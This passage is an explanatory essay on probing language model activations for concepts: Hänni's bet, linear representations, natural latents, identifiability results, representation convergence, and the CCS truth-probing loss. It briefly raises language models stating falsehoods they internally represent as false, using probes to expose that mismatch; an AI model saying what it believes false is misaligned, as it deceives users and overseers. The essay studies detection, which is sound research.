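# The assumption behind probing: do natural concepts and well-designed losses recover a model's own concepts?

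## What the assumption says

A probe is a small function that researchers train to read a concept from a neural network's internal activity, without changing the network. The concept might be whether a sentence is true, whether its subject is plural, or where an object sits in a picture. Probes matter most when a model's output doesn't reliably show what the model represents internally. For example, a language model may output a false statement while representing it internally as false, and a probe that read this representation would reveal the mismatch.

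A probe that scores well gives the answers its designers wanted. This doesn't establish that the probe has found the model's own version of the concept, but most of the interest in probing depends on that further claim. Kaarel Hänni, writing for a team of six in early 2023, stated the claim in one sentence in the post *Searching for a model's concepts by their shape* and described it as a bet. Some terms in that sentence need explaining first.

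### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes the next stage as a long chain of computations called layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network then transforms each token's list. The model uses the last token's final list to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

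A model's activations are the numbers it computes at a given layer for a given input. Together they form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per number. BERT, an early language model, computes 768 numbers per token at each layer, and larger models compute thousands. A direction is an arrow in this space. Multiplying the matching coordinates of an activation vector and a direction, then adding up the products, gives how far the vector extends along that direction. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of cats. Different cats all tend to score high on directions such as "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so they end up in the same region of the space.

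The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store concepts this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace its current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and find an early sign of it in word vectors. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that one fixed vector leads from male words to female ones. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a formula for the hypothesis, in which each concept has its own vector and the activation vector is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts that the input calls up.

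The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a direction, is false. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week around a circle. The weak form, that some features are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that the failed case was not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose tying every claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset. A successful linear probe therefore tells us about one layer and one dataset, and a failed one does not show that the concept is missing, since the model may store it in another shape or another layer.

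### Two supervised probes

Supervised probing starts with labeled data. Researchers collect inputs, have people or a program label each one with the concept's value, run the model on them, and save the activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this method can only find concepts that someone was already looking for and had defined well enough to label.

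There are two standard ways to get a direction from labelled activations. Regression fits a weight for each coordinate so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the labels. The other method takes the difference between the average activation of the "true" examples and that of the "false" ones, which requires no fitting.

The difference of class averages and regression can give different directions, as an example with two coordinates shows. Let t be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let n be something unrelated, such as how formal the sentence is, that averages zero in both groups. Suppose the first coordinate of the activations is t + n and the second is n. The class averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference points along the first axis, which is the direction in which truth shifts the activations. Regression instead finds the weights (1, −1), which recover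 t exactly because subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels n.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that these are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. They respond differently to a change of units. In the toy case, doubling the scale of the first coordinate doubles the difference of averages along that axis but halves the regression weight. Results about one therefore do not automatically support claims about the other. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes a related distinction: a linear classifier may separate the values of a concept perfectly even where no consistent direction leads from one value to another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the assumption that a model represents features linearly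 from the assumption that a linear function can recover them.

### The formal statement

In Hänni's formalism, a concept is a function c from the set X of possible inputs to values. For example, truth maps a sentence to a number between 0 and 1, and the horizontal position of the main object maps a picture to a coordinate.

A feature is also a function on inputs, but it is computed from the model's activations. If g(x) denotes the activations that the model computes on input x, a feature f has the form f(x) = h(g(x)), where h is some simple function, such as a reading along one direction. h has to be simple because activations usually hold enough information to reconstruct much of the input, so a sufficiently elaborate h could compute the concept from that information. The model would then have contributed little to the feature.

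The last ingredient is a loss L, which takes a table with one value for each concept c on each input x and returns a number. The designer must choose L so that this number is exceptionally low when the table holds the concepts' true values. The search assigns a feature f_c to each concept, fills the table with the values f_c(x), and keeps the assignment that makes L small.

The assumption is that "if the concepts in C are natural enough and L is designed ...", the features the search finds are the model's versions of those concepts. Here C is the set of concepts and L is the loss.

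Ordinary supervised probing is a special case. Given inputs x₁ to xₙ with known values of c, take

L = Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − c(xᵢ))²

and search for the f that makes it smallest. If f has to be a direction, this is the least-squares regression described above. Hänni notes that a penalty on large weights, plus a function that squeezes outputs into the range from 0 to 1 where the concept calls for it, yields the probes that an earlier study had used to look for chess concepts in the game-playing system AlphaZero. The difference of class averages also fits the scheme, with another loss: among all directions of length one, it is the direction along which the two averages lie furthest apart.

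The formalism's generality is useful when examples can't be labeled. Suppose a model assigns utilities to outcomes, but nobody knows what those utilities are. One can still write down relations that any utility must obey and search for a feature that obeys them. The post proposes listing such relations, turning each into a penalty, and taking their weighted sum. For truth, one relation is that a statement and its negation should receive values that sum to 1. On the pair "2+2 is 4" and "2+2 is not 4", the penalty is (1 − f(first) − f(second))². Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free method whose results prompted the post, uses a relation of this kind. For a model trained to predict how a physical system evolves, the post proposes looking for features that stay constant over time within one run but vary between runs, to see whether the search recovers energy and momentum.

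One good reason to prefer relations to labels, even where labels exist, is that labels record what is true, or what people think is true, while the probe is meant to find what the model represents as true. These differ on any question the model gets wrong, and training on the label then pushes the probe slightly away from its target. The negation relation avoids this problem, because a model that wrongly represents "dolphins are fish" as true can still represent "dolphins are not fish" as false.

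But the definition requires only that the true values give a low loss, so other values could do so too. Only the condition that L is "designed well" rules them out, so that condition already contains a large part of the assumption.

### Why the search covers more than features

Ideally the search would run through a complete list of the model's features, meaning the units the model actually computes with. No such list existed in 2023, and Hänni concedes that a simple function of activations is not necessarily a feature in this sense. Searching a list also poses a technical problem, because gradient descent, the usual way to minimise a loss, improves a candidate through many small adjustments and so needs a continuous range of candidates.

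So the post uses a larger, smooth set of functions instead and calls its members prefeatures. For the language model GPT-J, the prefeatures could be all functions of the form σ(a + b₁z₁ + … + b_dz_d), where z₁ to z_d are the activations at the last token in the last layer, a and b₁ to b_d can be any numbers, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Almost any set of this kind includes functions that play no part in the model's computation.

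If we searched a true list of features, a search that went wrong would still return something the model uses, but under the wrong name. A search over prefeatures can also return a combination of activations that happens to satisfy the loss but corresponds to nothing in the model. Hänni suggests a partial remedy, which is to add a term to the loss that penalises complicated prefeatures, such as those with many large weights. This term depends on the candidate's parameters, whereas the other terms depend only on its values. It favours simple candidates, but experiments are needed to test whether these are also the model's own.

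### Ramsification and naturalness

The search closely resembles an approach in the philosophy of science to words for things that nobody can observe directly. On one view, such words get their meaning from the theory that introduces them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* gives the example of "force", whose meaning comes from Newton's laws of motion together with laws about particular forces such as gravitation. Frank Ramsey and later David Lewis, in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970), turned this view into a method. It replaces the theory's new terms with blanks and defines them as whatever fills the blanks and makes the theory's statements true.

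Hänni calls the method Ramsification and uses a version that tolerates error. Given the miniature theory "Electrons have charge. Things with charge tickle you. Electrons cause lightning," one picks the meanings of "electron" and "charge" that make as many of its sentences true as possible. Likewise, in probing by relations, the concepts are the undefined terms, the model's features are the candidate meanings, and the loss measures how badly the theory fits.

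The parallel brings a known difficulty, which Max Newman raised in a review of a book by Bertrand Russell. He objected that statements with blanks of this kind are trivially satisfied. If any collection of things may count as a property or a relation, something will almost always fit the required pattern, so we learn almost nothing from the fact that something fits. *Ramsey sentences, structural realism and trivial realization* (2005) disputes that this defeats the philosophical position Newman was attacking. For probing, though, the worry is practical. Hänni raises a version of it, that some convoluted meaning will probably fit the theory very well. He proposes to draw candidate meanings only from what a trained model has learned, because a machine that learns useful representations should hold many reasonable abstractions. This is the most attractive idea in the post, but it loses some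 of its force once the search moves from features to prefeatures, because the convoluted candidates come back in.

The restriction to learned features gives "natural enough" a fairly definite meaning. In a footnote, Hänni proposes counting the relations and labels one has to specify before the search settles on the concept. If two or three relations are enough, the concept has a short description given the model's representations, so it must be very natural for that model. If the probe needs thousands of labels, the concept may still be recoverable, but it is natural in a much weaker sense. This count puts supervised and label-free probing on the same scale.

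The count of relations is a useful rough guide, but it depends on how the relations are divided up. A single relation may cover a million sentences, and in principle one could combine every input into one enormous relation, as noted in another footnote in the post. A more serious problem is that one can only say "three relations were enough" after establishing that the search returned the intended concept, which is what the bet was supposed to deliver. Naturalness in this sense therefore has to be checked afterwards, using evidence other than the low loss.

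### Two opposite dangers

Hänni names two ways for the search to fail, and a remedy for either tends to worsen the other.

A designer who specifies too many relations or labels may build in wrong assumptions about how the model divides up the world, and then search for something the model does not contain. This could easily happen with one of the post's own proposals, which extends the negation relation to all the rules of logic, so that a feature for truth must also respect inferences of the form "P; if P then Q; therefore Q". In ordinary English, "suppose P; then Q" may mean that Q is likely given P, that both hold, or that P implies Q, and nobody knew which reading language models follow. A loss built on the wrong reading would penalise the right feature.

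With too few requirements, the search lacks direction and finds something other than the intended concept. The post gives the example of looking for a model's preferences among gambles by requiring a feature to obey the standard axioms of rational choice. Ranking the gambles by the expected value of any quantity satisfies those axioms. If the gambles differ in how much rain they would bring, a ranking by expected rainfall passes as easily as a ranking by what the model favours.

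For probing to succeed, the concept has to be roughly the most natural candidate, for the model, that satisfies the given relations. Any other candidate that is at least as natural must violate at least one of them. A designer can test this condition only against the alternatives they think of.

The post offered no data on how often real searches satisfy the assumption. Hänni called the post an interim report and said the team had run none of the experiments the framework suggested, except some that predated it. Hänni also acknowledged that the framework might lead to nothing in practice.

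### Three standards of success

A probe can succeed in three senses, each stronger than the last, and writers on probing have not always distinguished them.

Decodability is the weakest claim. It means that the concept's value can be read from the activations. For example, a subject's number is decodable from BERT's activations if a probe can use them to tell singular subjects from plural ones in sentences outside its training set. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects such results with the philosophical notion of carrying information, as smoke carries information about fire. Harding makes this notion precise in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023). The uncertainty in the labels, minus the probe's average prediction error in bits (its cross-entropy loss), is a lower bound on the information that the activations hold about the concept. If half the subjects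 are plural, each label has one bit of uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits guarantees at least 0.7 bits of information. The model may not use this information.

Agreement is a stricter condition, which requires the probe to give the same values as the model's own variable, even on inputs unlike those in the probe's training data. Negated sentences can test this. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" might have learned only that "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, in which case it would also mark "Paris is not the capital of France" as true. Herrmann and Levinstein report that one published probe for truth failed in this way, with its accuracy on common facts falling from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negations.

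High accuracy is evidence for agreement between the probe and the model only on questions the model can be expected to get right. On other questions, a good probe should reproduce the model's mistakes. Harding imagines BERT rejecting the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. A probe that agrees with the model would then label the word a verb, and would be marked wrong because the human label is "noun".

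The strongest standard is use, which requires that the model's later computation depend on what the probe reads. Researchers test this by intervening on the model. For example, a language model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" after the word "People". If researchers edit the activations so that the probe reads singular instead of plural, and the model then favours "is", they have evidence that it was using that information. Herrmann and Levinstein choose this example because the right outcome is easy to state. The right outcome is harder to state for truth, because a model might use the same belief to inform or to deceive. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat a successful probe as a source of hypotheses about what a model uses, which interventions must then confirm.

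Read literally, the bet requires agreement, meaning that the features found are the model's versions of the concepts. It is less clear whether the bet also requires use. Hänni describes features as the units a model computes with, which suggests that it does, but remarks in a footnote that one might be content with an accurate reading that does not help change the model's behaviour. Decodability alone would not win the bet on either interpretation. How much each result below counts for or against the assumption depends on which of these standards it bears on.

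## Do different learners form the same concepts? Proofs and comparisons between networks

The assumption behind probing requires concepts that are "natural enough" for the model, but Hänni's count of relations or labels can measure this only after a search has succeeded. Another approach is to compare learners. If systems that learn from the same world tend to form the same concepts, whatever their design, it is sensible to probe a network for concepts that people use. But if they can predict equally well with unrelated concepts, the network may not contain the concept we are probing for.

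### Equal predictions, different variables

Two weather forecasters can agree on every forecast while tracking different quantities. Suppose one records temperature and humidity, and the other records only their sum and difference. Each can compute the other's numbers, so both can make the same forecasts, but neither of the second forecaster's variables is temperature. Theories with exactly the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures, a general problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

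In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) contrast this indeterminacy with signs that different learners' concepts converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down what it could plausibly mean. Engineers can often merge different trained networks into one that works, but this is weaker evidence because the networks usually derive from the same earlier network. These observations make convergence plausible but don't explain when to expect it, so Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee it.

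### Natural latents

A latent variable is a quantity that a model doesn't observe directly but uses to explain what it does observe. In Wentworth and Lorell's setting, two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to everything that could happen in two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each uses their own latent to explain the connection between the parts, and the two latents may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses.

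The answer depends on two properties. A latent Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Once we know Λ, learning about one part gives us no further information about the other. A latent satisfies redundancy if either part alone determines it, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent natural if it has both properties.

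Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with two well-separated chunks of the gas as X₁ and X₂. Temperature is redundant because it can be measured from either chunk. It also mediates, because once the temperature is known, the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk carry almost no information about those in the other. Chaotic collisions have removed any finer correlation between them.

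The central theorem is that any mediator determines every redundant latent. Information shared by X₁ and X₂ has to pass through the mediator, and a redundant latent consists entirely of shared information. In the exact case, if Λ′ is redundant, then Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). If Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and therefore so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Since both equal Λ′, Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if Λ′ is constant once Λ is fixed.

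A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it, and the largest redundant latent, since it determines every other redundant latent. Two natural latents over the same parts of the world determine each other, so if Alice and Bob each use one, they have the same concept under different names.

Alice therefore gets her guarantee if her latent is natural, because Bob's latent mediates by assumption. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a mediator has this guarantee only if it is natural. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂: once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, X₁ alone must determine it and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

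Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately, so the theorem comes with an error bound. In one example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which for zeros and ones is the more frequent outcome, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the two batches can have different medians when the coin is nearly fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first.

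A rough calculation confirms this figure. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is uncertain only for coins whose bias falls in a band about 0.06 wide around one half. The uncertainty in that band is roughly one bit, so the average over all coins is about 0.06 bits. The theorem bounds the final error by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, here 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A pure guess would leave one bit of uncertainty, so the coin's bias determines Carol's median almost completely.

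### What the guarantee leaves out

To apply this to probing, suppose Alice is a person with a concept and Bob is a network. If the concept is a natural latent and the network's latent mediates, then some function of the network's latent gives the concept. This is a weak form of decodability, because the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the function may be.

Suppose Bob's latent is the complete state of one chunk of the gas, including the velocity of every molecule. Temperature is a function of that state, but it depends on the squares of the velocities. In a gas at rest, the velocities average to zero whether the gas is hot or cold, so a linear probe on them would not find temperature. Bob also has no separate variable for temperature, and the theorem doesn't imply that he ever computes it. Hänni's restriction to simple functions is meant to exclude cases like this.

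Wentworth and Lorell give a reason to expect more, which is that a system with limited room for intermediate results should favour small mediators, and the natural latent is the smallest. This is an intuition about trained systems, and they do not prove it. It is also hard to apply to language models, because attention lets later tokens draw directly on earlier ones. Information can bypass the activations at any single position, so those activations need not mediate between the earlier text and the later text.

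Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be computed from either observable alone, and the observables are independent once that quantity is fixed. The heights of fathers and their adult sons don't meet this condition. They are correlated, and shared genes explain much of the correlation, but neither height is enough to determine those genes. It is hard even to say what the two observables would be for the concept of truth.

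Natural latents give "natural enough" a precise meaning that does not depend on any particular probe. They support the assumption behind probing for concepts like temperature, which many separate pieces of evidence reveal, but they do not show whether a network stores such a concept in a form that a linear probe can read.

### When two language models must match

A second group of theorems deals with activations directly. These theorems belong to identifiability theory, which studies how far a model's outputs fix its insides. A language model's last step has a simple form. Let f(x) be the final-layer activations for a text x, and let g(y) be a fixed vector that the model has learned for each possible next token y. Then

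p(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. Only the products f(x) · g(y) matter. We can therefore multiply every activation vector by an invertible matrix and undo the change in the token vectors, and no prediction will change. This is the forecasters' sum and difference in thousands of dimensions.

Geoffrey Roeder and colleagues proved in 2021 that if two models of the same width give identical predictions and meet a condition called diversity, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear map. Diversity means that the activations and the differences between token vectors fill the whole space instead of lying in a flat slice of it. This condition is easy to meet. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens and on the order of a thousand dimensions.

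If the activations of two models are related by an invertible matrix, a linear probe for one can be converted into a linear probe for the other. Let f(x) = M f̃(x), where f and f̃ are the activations of the two models and M is the matrix. If a probe with direction w measures a concept in the first model, a probe with direction Mᵀw gives exactly the same values in the second. But M can stretch some directions and shrink others, so lengths, angles and distances may differ between the models. The share of the variance that a direction explains may also differ, so a concept could be prominent in one model and barely noticeable in the other.

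*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement of equal width. It shows that two models make identical predictions exactly when their activations match, up to an invertible linear map, on the subspace that affects the products. Outside this subspace, the activations can differ arbitrarily, even non-linearly. A probe that relies on activations outside the subspace may therefore work on one model and fail on another that makes the same predictions.

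They then ask which linear properties all such models share. Their definition of linear probing uses the model's own answers instead of human labels. Suppose a text s is followed by a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model can be linearly probed for q if a linear function of its activations for s alone, converted to probabilities in the usual way, reproduces the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no" after seeing both s and q. If the relevant directions lie within the subspace that affects predictions, either all models with the same predictions have this property or none do.

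The theorem does not establish which of the two is true. It rules out a linear readout being an accident of one training run, but it gives no reason to expect such a readout. It also requires exactly equal predictions and a shared vocabulary. Two models would make equal predictions if both had enough capacity to match the true distribution of text and training found the optimum. But the formula above gives every token a nonzero probability, and some sequences never occur in real text, so matching the true distribution exactly may be impossible.

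Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, tested the property on Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). They fitted linear probes to the models' own answers and measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For questions about a sentence's tense, the final-layer mismatch was about 0.02 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. The fit was best for tense and truthfulness. It was weaker or depended on the model for a text's language and for whether a statement was subjective. It also changed with the layer and the wording of the question.

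They found that Llama was poor at recognising subjective statements, but probes on its middle layers could still approximately recover its wrong answers. However, fitting a probe to the model's answers assumes that what the model outputs when questioned matches what it represents.

### From matching networks to human concepts

The theorems so far relate one network to another. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) call a representation statistically identifiable if every successful training run produces the same one, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability is stronger, because it also requires the representation to match the factors that generated the data. Even if every network learned the same representation, its variables could mean nothing to us.

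Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to make the connection to human concepts. They assume that a set of discrete concepts, such as topic or sentiment, generates both a text and its next token. For a model trained to the optimum, they derive

f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b,

where cᵢ runs over all possible combinations of concept values, A is a matrix and b a constant vector. The activations are then a linear mixture of log-probabilities, one for each combination of concepts that might lie behind the text. If this is right, linear probes work because the activations already contain the relevant probabilities in linear form.

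The derivation needs the diversity condition and three others. First, the text and its next token must together almost determine which concepts produced them. Second, the probable concepts must change little from one token to another among those the proof uses. Third, adding one of these tokens to the text instead of another must barely change the probable concepts. The second condition shrinks the error, but it also shrinks the term that carries the concepts, because the matrix A is built from those same differences between tokens.

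Another problem is that we generally can't invert the matrix A to recover every probability. Thirty yes-or-no concepts have about a billion combinations, but the activations have only a few thousand coordinates. Liu and colleagues' result on linear probing covers pairs of texts that differ in a single concept. Ordinary texts differ in many concepts at once, so a probe for one concept can also respond to others.

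Their test on real models used 27 binary concepts. For each one they computed the difference in activations between paired inputs and trained a linear classifier on the same pairs. In the Llama-2 and Pythia model families, each classifier lined up well with the difference for its own concept and poorly with the differences for other concepts, as the theory predicts. But a classifier trained to separate two groups will usually point roughly from one to the other, so we would expect the same result if the theory were wrong and the concepts happened to be linearly separable. The theory's more distinctive claim, that the activations encode log-probabilities over combinations of concepts, remains largely untested.

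### Close predictions are not enough

Two real models never make exactly the same predictions, so we need to know whether nearly equal predictions imply nearly matching activations. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that they don't. The KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map brings their activations close together.

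Their construction starts with a model whose token vectors are arranged in a circle, with each text's activations pointing towards the vector of its most likely next token. A second model swaps the tokens' positions and moves each text's activations to match. If the vectors are long, both models assign nearly all the probability to the same next token for every text, so their predictions almost coincide. Yet in general no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. The models differ only in how they rank the very unlikely tokens, which barely affects the KL divergence.

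Nielsen and colleagues also found this in practice. Some of the image classifiers they trained on a standard set of small pictures had clearly dissimilar representations despite similar accuracy, apparently for the same reason. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that size or the training process pushes networks towards a common solution in ways the theorems do not capture.

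In a follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) showed that the problem can affect probing. They trained a "teacher" network to recognise 33 classes of birds and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour, then trained "student" networks to imitate its class predictions. Students that minimised the KL divergence matched or beat the teacher at naming the birds, but linear probes for the attributes did only slightly better on these students than random guessing (about 3% accuracy). Other students learned to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores before conversion to probabilities. Probes on the better of these came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy.

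So two networks can give nearly the same answers even when a concept is easy to read from one and almost unreadable in the other. The representations in this experiment had only ten dimensions, which left little room for anything the students did not need. Large language models have far more dimensions, but their standard training loss is a form of KL divergence. The paper does use the KL divergence to bound the distance between logits, but the bound depends on the smallest probability a model ever assigns. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it allows the squared distance to be more than 20 million times the divergence.

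Almost all of this work concerns the final layer, but researchers often probe the middle ones. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to these layers. If a model's outputs are identifiable, its intermediate activations are too, up to rotations, reflections and shifts plus some error. The error is small when the later layers roughly preserve distances. Nelson and colleagues note that this condition is hard to check in practice.

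### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The theorems leave many questions open, which is a reason to compare real networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rose with the models' capability.

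*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two flaws in such comparisons, both of which make large models look more alike than they are.

One flaw comes from width, the number of coordinates in a representation. Many similarity scores add up the correlations between two networks' coordinates. With a limited number of inputs, some coordinates correlate by chance, and wider networks have more pairs that can. For unrelated representations, the chance level of a typical score grows in proportion to the width divided by the number of inputs. In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, this ratio ranged from 0.19 to 8.

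The other flaw comes from depth. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network should correspond to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 chances for a high score, and deeper networks have more.

The remedy is a permutation test. The data are images with matching captions, so shuffling the captions destroys any real connection between what the two networks process. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times. For each shuffle, they applied the same order to every layer and recomputed the highest score over all pairs of layers. This shows how high the final number gets by chance for those two networks. They then rescaled the real score so that zero means it was no higher than the cutoff for the top 5% of chance results, and one means perfect similarity.

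They applied the test to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. The result depended on the similarity measure. Global scores such as centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare the whole pattern of similarities among all inputs. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Neighbourhood scores count how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both networks. Their correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. By chance, only about 1% of the neighbours would match, whatever the width of the networks.

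Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which inputs they represent as near each other, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They also found that the distances to these shared neighbours differ between networks. Their hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because networks with the same overall geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) suggests why language models might need scale to become similar to vision models. A passage and its continuation come from the same document, so they share its author's wording and style as well as its subject. A model trained to predict one from the other should therefore use some of its directions to represent style, which has no counterpart in a picture. The argument is heuristic, but it illustrates how a learner's concepts depend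 on its task as well as on the world.

### Local and global, or neighbours and distances?

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) challenged the emphasis on local structure. The neighbourhood score is local and ignores distances, whereas the global scores cover all the inputs and depend on numerical similarities. So their results might differ because of how they treat distances, and not because one is local and the others are global.

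To separate the two, You and colleagues used a global measure that ignores distances. It compares the networks' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points. For 1,024 inputs it has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks have in common. After the same correction for chance, the trees overlapped significantly in each of the same 204 pairs of models. The overlap generally increased with model size, much as the neighbourhood score did, and the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

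This correlation is only modest evidence that networks share large-scale structure, because the "global" score partly repeats the local one. The minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

Their other, more informative finding came from keeping the shared neighbours and shared links fixed but reducing the credit for each one according to how much its length differed between the two networks. With a lenient penalty, about 85% of the original overlap remained. With a stricter one, under which a 10% difference in length removes more than half the credit, between 35% and 39% remained. With a penalty ten times stricter again, the figure was below 6%, although almost any pair of networks would do badly on that test. More importantly, similarity rose less with model size as the penalty grew, for both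 neighbours and tree links. Larger networks are more alike in which inputs they place close together, but there is much less evidence that they are converging on the distances between them.

### What shared neighbourhoods offer a probe

If networks share neighbourhoods, then a concept that rarely changes between close neighbours in one network should also rarely change between them in others. A person could label a few examples and extend each label to nearby inputs, and this should work across many networks. Such a concept is natural in Hänni's sense, because a few labels are enough to determine it. Concrete categories, such as the kind of object a picture shows, are good candidates.

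Most probes look for a direction, which shared neighbourhoods do not guarantee. If points lie on a straight line and a concept is false for the left half and true for the right half, a linear probe separates the halves perfectly. Coiling the line into a flat spiral, with wide gaps between the turns, preserves every point's neighbours, except perhaps for a few points near the ends, and leaves the minimum spanning tree unchanged. But no straight cut separates the inner half of the spiral from the outer half. A linear probe could therefore succeed on one network and fail on another even though the two get nearly perfect scores on both measures.

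The measurements also compare networks only with each other, so they don't show whether the shared groupings are the ones people have in mind, or whether either network uses them in its later computation. Because the inputs are images and their captions, the networks' groupings can match only on the sort of content that appears in both. Truth is a different kind of concept, because a sentence and its negation differ in truth but have nearly the same words and the same subject. They may well be close neighbours in every network, and a method that relied on neighbourhoods would then give both the same answer.

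## What a minimal loss leaves undetermined

Even if a network contains the concept we want, the search can return something else with an equally low loss, unless the loss is "designed well". We can partly work out mathematically how far a given loss narrows down what the search can return, and several proposed losses narrow it down much less than one might hope.

### The CCS loss, term by term

CCS is the best-known label-free method. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, designed it to find what a language model represents as true without using any correct answers. They start from a list of yes-or-no questions and turn each question q into two texts. One text, x⁺, ends in "Yes" ("Are cats mammals? Yes"), and the other, x⁻, ends in "No". The probe p takes a weighted sum of the activations for a text, adds a constant, and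 converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true. The loss for one question is

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

and training minimises its average over all questions.

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the probabilities of the two opposite answers add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 meets this condition, so Burns and colleagues added the second term, for confidence, which is zero only if the probe gives at least one of the answers a probability of 0. The confidence term would not be enough alone either, because it is zero for a probe that always outputs 0. Using both terms excludes both probes, since a probe with a constant output k has a loss of (2k − 1)² + k², which is never below 0.2.

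The two texts also differ in their last word. A probe that detects the ending "Yes" outputs 1 for every x⁺ and 0 for every x⁻, which makes both loss terms zero regardless of which answers are correct. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalise the activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts separately, subtracting each group's average. Any weighted sum of the activations then has the same average in both groups, so a linear probe can't put all the "Yes" texts above 0.5 and all the "No" texts below it.

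After training, the answer to a question is "Yes" if the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", because swapping the ends of a consistent probe leaves its loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy.

### Any yes-or-no property fits

Burns and colleagues expected this loss to pick out truth because few other features of a language model were likely to satisfy the same relations. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the form of the loss does not support this expectation.

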